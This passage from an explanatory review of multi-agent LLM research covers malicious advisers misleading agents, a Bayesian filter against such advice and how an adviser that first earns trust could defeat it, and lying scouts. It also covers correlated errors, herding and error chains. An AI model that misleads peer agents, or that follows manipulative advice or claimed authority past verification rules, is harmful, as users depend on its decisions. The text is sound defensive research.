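| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% | −0.51 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 28% | 100% | −0.49 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% | −0.17 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% | −0.39 | 0.45 |
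| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% | −0.63 | 0.50 |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% | −0.47 | 0.54 |

Malicious advice lowered agents' success rate by an average of 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. In online commerce, agents with a malicious adviser found the best deal 22% of the time, less often than picking a listing at random would have. Code merging had the smallest drop, 25.8 points.

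Skill at a task did not predict resistance to malicious advice. Across the 18 combinations of model and environment, the correlation between success when working alone and success under malicious advice was 0.28, which could easily be chance. But 18 cases are too few to rule out a true correlation as high as about 0.65. The six models also had nearly the same average success when working alone, so the experiment could not show much about whether more capable models are more vigilant.

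Commerce and code had only ten tasks each and web navigation had four, so Claude Opus 4.8's fall from 75% to 0% in web navigation amounts to three tasks. The instructions also presented web navigation as a game, which may have made the models less careful than they would be with a real download.

Robinson and colleagues instructed the adviser to mislead, so their results do not show how often advisers do so unprompted. They cite an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents acted on other agents' unverified claims. An adviser outside the laboratory may not know the best option, which would make it less effective at misleading, but it could also send longer messages and learn from earlier failures.

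### Why agents followed advice that they rated as harmful

Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the adviser's recommended action from −1, for one that would defeat the task, to 1, for the best possible step. Every model gave malicious recommendations a negative average rating and helpful ones a positive average rating (last two columns of the table), but the models often followed both kinds.

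Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models can evaluate advice but don't do so unprompted because they trust others too readily. They suggest that training models to satisfy people's requests may have caused this. The result resembles the belief-action gap in strategic games.

The adviser's arguments may also have changed the models' judgement. In the filter that Robinson and colleagues built from these ratings, the model rates the proposed action without seeing the adviser's message. A model could rate a link as dangerous under those conditions and still be persuaded by a good argument for it. It would then have failed to judge the content of the advice, rather than failed to suspect its source.

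The effect of a simple warning gives some evidence about which explanation is right. Robinson and colleagues told the agents that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative, and that they should follow it only if they believed it was correct. This should have helped if the models had merely neglected to be suspicious, and it raised average success under malicious advice by 18.1 points. But the gain was only 0.8 points in code merging, where the malicious adviser raised technical objections to the correct repair. An agent that cannot see what is wrong with an objection gains little from suspecting the adviser's motive. The warning also reduced success with a helpful adviser by 15.6 points.

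*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, by Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, gives stronger evidence that models respond to the source as well as the argument. They had one model try to change another's answer to contentious yes-or-no questions, using the same argument each time. The second model changed its answer about 17 percentage points more often when the two had first made three turns of small talk unrelated to the question.

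Buyl and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire about how much they trusted their partner. Across different ways of building trust, the correlation between the models' answers and how easily they were persuaded ranged from −0.34 to 0.13, so a developer could not identify easily misled agents by asking them how much they trust an adviser. The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old.

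### A filter that hides the adviser's arguments

Robinson and colleagues' filter uses the models' ability to rate actions and keeps the adviser's arguments away from the decision. It makes three separate queries to a model and combines the results with a short formula:

1. One query reads the advice and extracts only the action it recommends.
2. Another query sees this action, but not the advice, and gives it a rating *v* between −1 and 1.
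3. A program treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the likelihood of such advice from a helpful adviser and (1 − *v*)/2 as its likelihood from a malicious one. It uses Bayes' rule to update λ, the estimated chance that the adviser is helpful, which starts at 0.5.
4. To avoid overreacting, the program moves λ only part of the way to the new value. The fraction is half the size of *v*, so a rating near zero changes little.
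5. A last query chooses an action without seeing either the advice or the rating.
6. If the two actions differ, the agent follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone.

Suppose the maintenance agent is right 70% of the time on its own, so τ is 0.7. It would inspect a pump, but the adviser recommends leaving the pump alone. If the agent rates that recommendation at −0.47, Bayes' rule gives a 26.5% chance that the adviser is helpful. The program lowers λ from 0.5 to 0.445, which is 23.5% of the way to 0.265, and the agent inspects the pump. A rating of 0.54 would raise λ only to 0.57, which is below τ, so the agent would still ignore the adviser.

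| Protection | Success with malicious advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Filter | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The filter recovered 36.4 of the 40.6 points lost to malicious advice, but it lowered agents' success rate by 17.2 points when the adviser was helpful. Agents succeeded 71.2% of the time with no adviser, and with the filter a helpful adviser added less than 3 points to that. Little of the benefit of good advice therefore remained, although Robinson and colleagues describe the filter as retaining it.

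These averages imply that the filter is the best policy only when between 32% and 39% of advisers are malicious, and then by less than half a point. Below that range, agents succeed more often with no protection, and above it they do better to ignore all advice. This comparison counts all failures equally, although installing a virus is worse than failing to find a download.

The poor trade-off comes largely from the choice of τ. Commerce and code tasks each consist of one decision, and a single rating can move λ only as far as 0.25 or 0.75. With τ at 0.2, the agent should therefore always follow the adviser, and Robinson and colleagues report 0% success with malicious advice and 100% with helpful advice in both environments. With τ at 0.8, the agent should never follow the adviser, and success was within about 2 points of its level without an adviser.

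With τ at 0.5, the agent follows any recommendation that it rates above zero. Averaged over commerce and code, this setting gave 57% success with malicious advice and 97% with helpful advice, compared with 65% and 78% when τ was set to the agent's own success rate. At these rates, the agent would do better using the adviser than ignoring it unless nearly three-quarters of advisers were malicious. The comparison is based on twenty tasks. Robinson and colleagues favour setting τ to the agent's own success rate.

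The lower threshold failed in web navigation. Models rated the correct links at only 0.05 on average, perhaps because most of the surrounding sites were dangerous. With τ at 0.5 and a helpful adviser, they succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 79% without an adviser. The filter was also less effective than the warning in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where models had more trouble recognising harmful moves. The filter has an advantage over methods that learn from a record because it needs no feedback about outcomes, but without that feedback it cannot correct a model whose ratings are wrong.

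### Finding the liar among several sources

When several sources describe overlapping facts, an agent can catch a lie without knowing the truth in advance. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based entirely on reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout reported on part of the situation, their reports overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the model that any scout might be unreliable.

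Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they contradict each other. "Learn who lies" drops a scout once it can be identified as the liar from its contradictions with two others. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the weaker Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally made up more of the gap between "trust everyone" and "learn who lies."

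The liar in this test was easier to catch than many real liars would be. It did not argue for its claims or respond to suspicion. It also had no accomplice, and two scouts telling the same lie could make an honest one look like the liar. A scout that lied in 10% of its reports would have a 28% chance of telling no lies in the first 12 decisions, and could then mislead the agent on the thirteenth. Anthropic tested only its own models, and *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that it published the results as a blog post without a formal paper or code.

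Anthropic concludes that its models understand that sources have incentives but tend not to act on this unless prompted. It does not recommend greater suspicion in general, because groups in another of its experiments made mistakes by overlooking facts that only one member knew.

### Sensitivity to a speaker's incentives

The adviser in Robinson and colleagues' experiments had no stated reason to mislead. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models make use of a motive when they know one. They compared models with a theory in which a speaker chooses what to say according to

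*w* × listener's gain + (1 − *w*) × speaker's gain

where *w* is how much the speaker cares about the listener. Suppose an inspection would cost the factory 10 more than leaving a machine alone and earn the adviser a fee of 2. The adviser gains from recommending it only if *w* is below one-sixth. If the fee were 10, it would gain whenever *w* was below one-half. A vigilant listener should therefore discount the recommendation more when the fee is higher or the adviser seems less benevolent.

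In a preliminary test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image, then saw another player's number. They moved their estimates less when the other player had offered the number as advice than when they had secretly seen that player's real answer. They also moved less when they were competing with the other player.

In the main controlled test, speakers recommended financial products, homes or medical treatments to listeners, with varying relationships to the listener and varying rewards. Wu and colleagues asked each model how benevolent the speaker was, how attractive the reward was and how good the recommended option was. They then checked whether the last answer followed from the other two, as the theory requires. The correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91 for four leading models that answered without extended reasoning,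 about 0.7 for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

The correlation was below 0.2 for all three models tested on 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised it to at most 0.31. The correlation was generally lower for longer messages. In one version of the test with this added sentence, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the messages and about zero for the longest quarter.

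Some of this decline may be due to differences in the material. The controlled scenarios were designed to have large differences in motive, whereas every YouTube speaker was paid to promote a product. Correlations tend to be lower when the inputs vary less, even if a model uses them equally well. The test also measures whether a model's judgements are consistent with one another, not whether it correctly identifies bad products. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

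### Advisers that earn trust before they lie

None of these experiments included the kind of adviser that the theory of self-interested advisers predicts, one that behaves well for a long time and then exploits the trust it has earned. Robinson and colleagues' adviser was either helpful or malicious throughout, and Anthropic's scout lied at the same rate from start to finish.

The filter's formula shows how such an adviser could defeat it. Suppose the maintenance agent, with τ at 0.7, receives ten recommendations and rates each at 0.54. The estimated chance that the adviser is helpful, λ, rises from 0.5 to 0.92. The next recommendation is malicious and the agent rates it at −0.47, but λ falls only to 0.90. Because this is still above τ, the agent follows advice that it has judged harmful. It would refuse only if the rating were below about −0.9. The agent could instead be designed to refuse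 any advice it rates badly, whatever the adviser's history, but it would then also refuse good advice that it had misjudged.

A fixed rule about what evidence an action requires can protect an agent even when someone talks it out of a correct belief. In another experiment by Basta and colleagues, models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule, though each had 960 conversations without valid confirmation, and they carried out at least 98% of the confirmed requests. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which had abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure. Ministral 3B broke the rule, usually after the user claimed to have authority.

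## When agreement among advisers is evidence

An agent that doubts one adviser can ask several others. If they all agree, that may be strong evidence, or it may be one opinion repeated, depending on how each adviser reached its answer.

### Five advisers or one

Suppose one of the factory's machines is making an unusual noise, and half of the machines that make this noise break down within a week. The maintenance agent asks five advisers, each right 70% of the time whether or not a breakdown is coming. All five say the machine will keep running.

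If the advisers judged independently, each answer multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Five answers turn even odds into 69 to 1, so the agreed answer is 98.6% likely to be right. Leaving the machine alone then has an expected cost of 1.4, compared with 20 for an inspection. If four advisers copied the first, the agent has only one opinion, which is 70% likely to be right. The expected cost of leaving the machine alone is then 30, so the agent should inspect it.

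The agent rarely knows which of these has happened. Suppose there is some chance that all five advisers took their answer from a single source that is right 70% of the time, and that otherwise they judged independently.

| Chance of a common source | Chance that the agreed answer is right | If a breakdown costs 100 | If a breakdown costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | leave it | leave it |
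| 5% | 91.8% | leave it | inspect |
| 10% | 87.3% | leave it | inspect |
| 20% | 81.6% | leave it | inspect |
| 50% | 74.2% | inspect | inspect |
| 100% | 70.0% | inspect | inspect |

Even a small chance that advisers share a common source removes much of the value of their agreement, because unanimity makes a common source more likely. Independent advisers of this quality all agree on only 17% of questions, while copies always agree, so five identical answers raise an initial 10% chance of a common source to 39%. In this example, a single dissenting vote rules out a common source, and an answer backed by four independent advisers against one is 92.7% likely to be right. A four-to-one vote is therefore better evidence than a unanimous one if the initial chance of a common source is above about 4%.

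Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, try to name the part causing a noise, and there are ten equally likely wrong answers. If both name the same part, they are 98% likely to be right, compared with 84.5% if they agree on a yes-or-no question.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, tested panels of agents that combined four small models with five prompt styles. On trivia and school mathematics, the winning answer was often more likely to be right than its vote share suggested, because the agents that were wrong gave different answers from one another. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the winning answer was often less likely to be right than its vote share suggested, because many agents made the same mistake.

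### Shared errors without copying

Advisers can make the same mistake without communicating. Two agents built on the same model share everything it learned in training, including its misconceptions. In an experiment by Anthropic, 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branches the same name.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports results for majority votes among agents running the same model. One GPT-4o-mini agent answered 74.8% of common-sense questions correctly, and a vote of three scored 75.6%. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have scored at least 84%. On school mathematics, voting raised Llama-3.1-8B from 76.4% to 87.6%, about the gain expected from independent errors. Voting can correct random arithmetic slips even when all the voters are the same model, but it cannot correct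 an error that they all make.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. Pravda.ru's *AI Consensus Fails Medical Fact-Checking* describes a study from Russia's Higher School of Economics in which models judged 108 medical claims as true, false or disputed. Experts considered 26% of the claims disputed, but the models gave that verdict for nearly 60%. Three strong models agreed on 90 of the claims, and their shared verdict was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single consistent model. This is a press account, but the result matches the case of the five advisers with one source. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the wisdom of crowds fails as a way to get truthful answers from language models.

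Advisers can also make the same mistake because they share a source. If five advisers read the same faulty temperature log, they can reason separately and still reach the same wrong conclusion. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* studies this by varying the fraction of retrieved documents that simulated traders have in common. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), five agents read the same feed of selected evidence for a rumour, and much of the resulting error remained after the researchers pooled or reviewed the agents' verdicts.

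An agent can estimate dependence from a joint record of its advisers' mistakes. Two independent advisers that are each wrong 30% of the time should both be wrong on 9% of questions. If the record shows that both are wrong on 20%, an answer they agree on is 75% likely to be right, instead of 84.5%.

Huang and colleagues measured the correlation between agents' successes and failures on similar questions. For pairs with different models, different prompts and no communication, it was already about 0.35. Some of this probably reflects the difficulty of the questions, since every agent tends to fail on the hardest ones. But an agent deciding how much to trust an agreed answer has to allow for that too. A standard formula for averages gives the number of independent advisers that *n* equally correlated ones are worth, where *r* is the correlation:

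n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

At a correlation of 0.35, twenty advisers are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above about 2.9. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit in a simplified model of agents that influence one another. When each agent attends to only a few of the messages it receives, the group's effective size stays bounded however many agents join.

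### Information cascades

Agents can start to copy one another even when each reasons correctly. Banerjee showed this in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) describes a version in which agents choose between two options one after another. Each has a private signal about which option is better and sees the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them. An agent that considers the options equally likely to be better follows its own signal.

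Suppose agents choose between A and B in turn, and each sees the earlier choices and its own signal, which is right 70% of the time. The first agent's signal favours A, so it chooses A. If the second agent's signal favours B, it has one signal for each option and chooses B. If it chooses A, its signal must also have favoured A. After two choices of A, a third agent whose signal favours B has two signals against one. A is still 70% likely to be better, so the agent ignores its own signal and chooses A. It would have chosen A with either signal, so its choice gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth agent and every agent after it therefore face the same decision as the third, a pattern called an information cascade.

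The first two signals are both right 49 times in 100 and both wrong 9 times in 100. Otherwise they conflict, and the process starts again with the next pair. Cascades therefore settle on the right option 49 times in 58, or 84.5% of the time. A line of a thousand agents nearly always ends in a cascade, but a simple majority of five agents that judged alone would be right almost as often (83.7%).

An observer who understands the cascade should give those thousand matching choices no more weight than two signals. A cascade is also easy to break because so little evidence supports it. One new public signal in favour of B would make the next agent follow its own signal again.

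Cascades depend on agents announcing choices rather than probabilities. If the third agent announced its probability for A, it would say 70% when its own signal favoured B and 92.7% when its signal favoured A. The fourth agent could then work out the signal, so no information would be lost. This is another advantage of forecasts over recommendations, but it requires agents to state their probabilities accurately. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, agents likewise exchange probabilities over actions, which can be relied on provided that the conversation is calibrated.

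### How readily language models follow their peers

Language models often give way to their peers without good reason. Wynn and colleagues had groups of three agents answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. They compared majority votes before and after this debate, using 100 questions from each of three tests and repeating each run five times.

| Group of three | Common sense | MMLU (general knowledge) | School mathematics |
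|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

Wynn and colleagues tested debate among ten combinations of three models, all small and now old. Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common sense, in seven on MMLU and in four on mathematics. Many of the differences are small enough to be chance, but the largest was a fall from 40% to 28%. Agents changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback had made the models too agreeable. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* reports the same asymmetry with simulated peers, whose answers and claimed authority the researchers could control.

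Much of the change that Huang and colleagues measured was probably not caused by communication, although their figures seem at first to show even stronger pressure. In chains, where each agent sees all the earlier answers, 32% of the agents that had been right about a TruthfulQA question on their own gave a wrong answer. But 23% of previously right agents also gave wrong answers in an arrangement where one hub agent saw everyone's answers and all the others still answered alone. Most of those changes must be ordinary variation between two runs of the same model. By that comparison, communication accounts for about 9 of the 32 percentage points in chains and only 2 or 3 of the 26 points in debates.

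The same comparison shows a clear benefit on school mathematics, where debate corrected 55% of initially wrong answers, compared with 25% in the hub arrangement. Debate also raised the average agent's accuracy on all five benchmarks, by 3 to 7 points, but the accuracy of the majority answer changed little across arrangements. The agents may mostly have moved to the answer a vote would have chosen anyway. That would explain why debate can look helpful when judged by individual agents' accuracy but useless compared with a vote.

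*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger groups. It adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each one. In the new version, each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents saw no counts, and 16 groups of 720 saw the running total of recommendations for each song. For half of those 16 groups, the list also put the most recommended songs first.

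Visible counts made every model's recommendations diverge from those of the independent group. The average divergence was about nine times that of the human participants when the songs were in random order, and four times when the most popular were listed first. The results also depended heavily on the first agents' choices. When the most popular songs were listed first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent group did, for all 13 models. Human groups tended to correct early accidents over time, but the models did so less.

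The comparison with people is rough because the human participants heard different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them. There is also no right answer about a song, so the experiment measures influence rather than error. Still, an agent that treats the number of recommendations as evidence of quality would often be misled, because much of that number came from the order in which the agents happened to act.

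Studies disagree on whether more capable models herd less. They did in Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, where models that reason before answering diverged less than half as far as the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level under the stronger influence. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the reverse for groups whose agents decide on applications one after another. Small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes an experiment in which more capable models generally kept a consensus in larger groups, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did so at 1,000 agents.

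These results do not all measure the same thing. The agents in the last experiment chose between two meaningless options, so they had no judgement of their own to give up. High agreement can mean that agents followed the first agent, or that they would have reached the same answer alone. Hashemi and colleagues used independent groups to distinguish these explanations, which makes their result more convincing for the models they tested.

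Agents also follow their peers less blindly when they can test a claim. In the software tasks in *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents built on frontier models usually inspected the code themselves before endorsing or acting on a peer's diagnosis.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Agents can all be wrong even when they reason well from what they know and don't copy one another. Suppose four agents must choose between two pumps. All four know the same three facts in favour of pump A. Each also knows one fact in favour of pump B that the other three don't. If every fact shifts the odds by a factor of 2.33, each agent has three facts against one and gives pump A an 84.5% chance of being better. But together they have three facts for A and four for B, so B is 70% likely to be better.

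Without discussion, the advisers would vote unanimously for the wrong pump. An agent that treated the four forecasts as independent would be 99.9% sure of A, because it would count the three shared facts four times. Psychologists call this distribution of facts a hidden profile.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents on tasks of this kind, such as hiring decisions, investments and property purchases. The agents' shared evidence supported the wrong option, and facts held by individual agents supported the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups built on Anthropic's other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could interpret the evidence, but the groups failed to pool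 it.

These rates show that discussion often leaves a majority's initial error in place. They do not measure how often groups fail in ordinary work, because Anthropic designed the tasks so that the initial majority view was wrong. Anthropic compares the result with research on people, who tend to discuss what everyone already knows and to withhold facts that only they know, or stop pressing them once the group agrees.

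### Whether one level of scepticism can work

Agents in Anthropic's lying-scout experiment believed a source they should have doubted, whereas a group in the hidden-profile tasks can fail by doubting one member who knows something decisive. Anthropic argues that making agents more or less sceptical in general would reduce one failure but increase the other, so trust has to depend on the source and the circumstances.

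A calculation supports the argument. Suppose three advisers say A and one says B, and each is right 70% of the time. An agent with a general level of trust *w* could multiply the odds by 2.33^w for each adviser. Its odds in favour of A are then

2.33^(3w) / 2.33^w = 2.33^(2w)

Raising *w* makes the agent more certain of A, and lowering it towards zero moves its estimate towards 50%, but the agent never prefers B while *w* is positive. To side with the dissenter, it has to treat the four advisers differently from one another. If the three that say A all relied on one temperature log and the fourth used a vibration sensor, the three count as a single opinion against the fourth's, and the odds are even. If the fourth adviser also knows that the log is faulty, B is the better choice. If the fourth adviser earns a fee whenever the agent chooses B, the odds favour A again.

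The warning in Robinson and colleagues' experiments and the instruction in Basta and colleagues' tests both made models reject more bad advice, but also more good advice.

However, a model can improve on both tests at once by judging better. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments. In Basta and colleagues' terms, Anthropic's argument is about caution, and Mythos 5 may have better discrimination. So the argument rules out a general instruction to be more sceptical, but it does not imply that reducing one failure must worsen the other.

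The two failures are also not exact opposites, because more trust from the others won't help if an agent never mentions its private fact. Anthropic doesn't report a direct test, which would run both experiments on the same model with different instructions about how sceptical to be.

### Keeping the evidence separate

The simplest protection against copying is to collect each adviser's answer before it sees anyone else's. This prevents cascades and lets the agent see who later changes their mind. But it does not remove errors that the advisers share through training, and it does not help with a hidden profile, where the first vote is unanimous and wrong. The agent should therefore also ask each adviser for its reasons, especially facts that the others may lack, so that it can weigh each fact once.

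Using different models can make errors less correlated. In Huang and colleagues' panels, sharing a model raised the correlation between two agents from 0.35 to 0.46, while sharing a style of prompt raised it by less than 0.01. Asking one model to play five different experts would therefore add little independence. The estimate is uncertain, though, because the same analysis attributes almost none of the variation between pairs to either factor, which is hard to reconcile with such a large effect from sharing a model.

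A different model also has to be accurate enough for its vote to help. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, replacing one of three Llama agents with the weaker Mistral lowered the group's accuracy on MMLU from 61.6% to 51.8%, before any debate. An agent with a record of each adviser's reliability could avoid much of this loss by giving the weaker adviser less weight.

Tracing sources lets the agent count pieces of evidence instead of advisers. If five recommendations rest on two independent reports, each right 70% of the time, the agreed answer is 84.5% likely to be right. It would be 98.6% likely if each recommendation rested on its own independent report. An adviser that checks something new adds more evidence than another that reads the same report. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study of 936 research agents in which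 reviews that ran the code and data found flaws that AI reviewers reading only the text had missed.

### Comparing answers with and without communication

Huang and colleagues built a system, CAGE-CAL, that estimates how likely a panel's winning answer is to be right from both the votes and the links between the voters. It works in four steps:

1. The same agents answer the question twice, once without communication and once after seeing some of the others' answers.
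2. For each run, the system draws a graph in which every agent is a point. The graph records each agent's confidence and answer, who saw whose answers, and how often each pair was right or wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions. It also groups agents that share a model, a style of prompt or an answer.
3. A neural network condenses each graph into a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other, to capture what communication changed.
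4. A final stage turns both lists and their difference into a probability that the winning answer is right. Huang and colleagues trained it on questions with known answers, partly with the Brier score.

They tested the system on five benchmarks, with agents that answered alone, debated, formed a chain, reported to a hub or passed answers up a tree. Separation is again the probability that a right answer gets a higher estimate than a wrong one.

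| Estimate of the panel's accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for the winning answer | 0.180 | 0.728 |
| The same share, rescaled on past cases | 0.070 | 0.726 |
| Best earlier trained method | 0.071 | 0.735 |
| CAGE-CAL | 0.056 | 0.836 |

Rescaling the vote share removes most of the calibration error by itself, so CAGE-CAL's main advantage is that it better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It also stayed well calibrated when Huang and colleagues tested it on an arrangement left out of training. Its calibration error rose only to 0.066, while the best earlier method's more than doubled to 0.158.

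Comparing the runs with and without communication, the step the system is named for, contributes little to these gains. A method based on simple summaries of the votes reached a separation of 0.748. Using the graph of the run with communication raised this to 0.813, and adding the run without communication raised it only to 0.819. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about how the agents were connected and which of them tended to fail together.

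Some of the gain may also have come from recognising the type of question. The largest gain was on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 23 kinds of task, where separation rose from 0.66 with the best earlier method to 0.90. The network receives a condensed version of each answer, so it could have learned which kinds of task the panels usually get wrong. That would be useful to an acting agent, but it would not detect false consensus.

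Huang and colleagues also used the estimates to choose which of the five arrangements' answers to accept for each question. This raised accuracy from 65.2% with the best single arrangement to 67.2%, but it required running all five. CAGE-CAL needs the models' token probabilities and a set of similar questions with known answers. A system with limited computing power could skip the second run for each question and would probably lose little accuracy in its estimates, since that run brought only a small gain.

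## How errors travel when decisions are chained

Advice may pass through several agents before it reaches the maintenance agent. One agent reads the sensors, another turns the readings into a diagnosis, a third writes a report, and the maintenance agent sees only the report. Advisers that answer in parallel can outvote one another's mistakes, but in a chain each agent builds on what the previous one sent.

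### A model of the hand-off

Suppose every message is either right or wrong. At each hand-off, the receiving agent spoils a correct message with probability *n* and corrects a wrong one with probability *r*. If the error rate before the hand-off is *e*, the rate after it is

e × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × n

The first term represents surviving errors, and the second represents new ones. In the table, the initial message is correct and *n* is 5%.

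| Chance of correcting an error | After 1 hand-off | After 5 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 19% | 27% | 33% |
| 30% | 5% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| 60% | 5% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

In the long run the error rate *e* stops changing, so each hand-off corrects as many errors as it adds. If *r* is the rate of correction and *n* is the rate of new errors, then e × r = (1 − e) × n, which gives e = n / (n + r). Only the ratio of *n* to *r* matters, so halving the rate of new errors lowers *e* as much as doubling the rate of correction.

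Each hand-off also multiplies the gap between the error rate and its long-run level by 1 − n − r. With a correction rate of 30%, about 1% of the original gap remains after ten hand-offs. By then, the error rate has fallen to 14.5% if the source was wrong 30% of the time, and risen to 14.1% if the source was always right.

The maintenance agent can follow the message "leave the machine alone" as long as that message is wrong less than 20% of the time. Without correction, the error rate passes 20% at the fifth hand-off, but it never exceeds 20% with a correction rate of 30%.

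The model assumes that every error is equally easy to correct, which is too optimistic when the agents share a blind spot. Suppose half of all new errors each have a 60% chance of being corrected at every hand-off, and the agents never notice the other half. The average correction rate for new errors is still 30%, but the error rate after ten hand-offs is 25% instead of 14%, and it keeps rising because the unnoticed errors accumulate.

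### How overconfidence compounds

Suppose an agent estimates that each of a plan's five independent steps is 95% likely to work. It will then give the whole plan a 77% chance of working (0.95⁵). If each step actually works 80% of the time, the plan's true chance is 33% (0.8⁵). The agent overstates each step's chance by 15 percentage points but the plan's by about 45. If the plan costs 50 and saves 100 only when every step works, the agent expects an average gain of 27, but the plan loses 17 on average.

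Errors too small to notice in one step can matter in a long task. An agent that states 99% confidence in steps that succeed 97% of the time would pass a calibration test with a tolerance of 2 points. Over 50 steps, its stated confidence implies a 61% chance that every step succeeds, but the real chance is 22%.

Multiplying is correct only if the steps are independent. If all five depend on the same wiring diagram, they may succeed or fail together, and the plan then works 80% of the time. The product of the stated figures, 77%, would then be nearly right, but only because the error from overstated figures offsets the error from assuming independence. An agent can avoid both errors by recording how often whole plans succeed and correcting the final figure from that record. This record grows slowly, since a five-step plan yields only one outcome.

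### What a flat statement loses

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes systems in which each agent receives only its predecessor's text, without confidence scores, sources or the original documents. In its example, one agent reports a company's costs as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The next agent calculates an increase of 8.3% from the false figure, and a third attributes the increase to supply-chain trouble. A reviewer that can check only whether the report is consistent then approves it.

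A hand-off can also lose information without adding anything false. The adviser in the earlier example correctly forecasts a 5% chance of a breakdown for 800 machines and 30% for another 200. A reporting agent might summarise both forecasts as "no breakdown expected", since both are below 50%. The maintenance agent then leaves all 1,000 machines alone and pays 10,000, when it could have paid 8,000 using the original forecasts. It would also have paid 10,000 if the adviser had always stated the base rate.

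An agent that states its result as fact also hides its doubts from later agents. Suppose each of five agents is 80% sure of its own step, assuming the earlier steps are right. If each passes on its result as fact, the last agent reports 80% confidence in a conclusion that is 33% likely to be right. To avoid this, each agent must multiply its own confidence by the figure it received, which it can do only if the message includes one.

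### How often language models correct or spoil what they receive

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, such as vaccines and the Roman Empire. Every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, so it had more information than the agents in Singh and Pawar's systems. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and scored how poorly reference facts supported them, partly by using a language model as judge. They then matched claims between consecutive answers.

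| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Error weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Error kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Error amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claim deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Correct claim spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Claim changed in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The 3.4% and 4.1% are not estimates of *n*, because the table has no row for claims that were right and stayed right. Without that row, it does not show what share of correct claims the agents made wrong.

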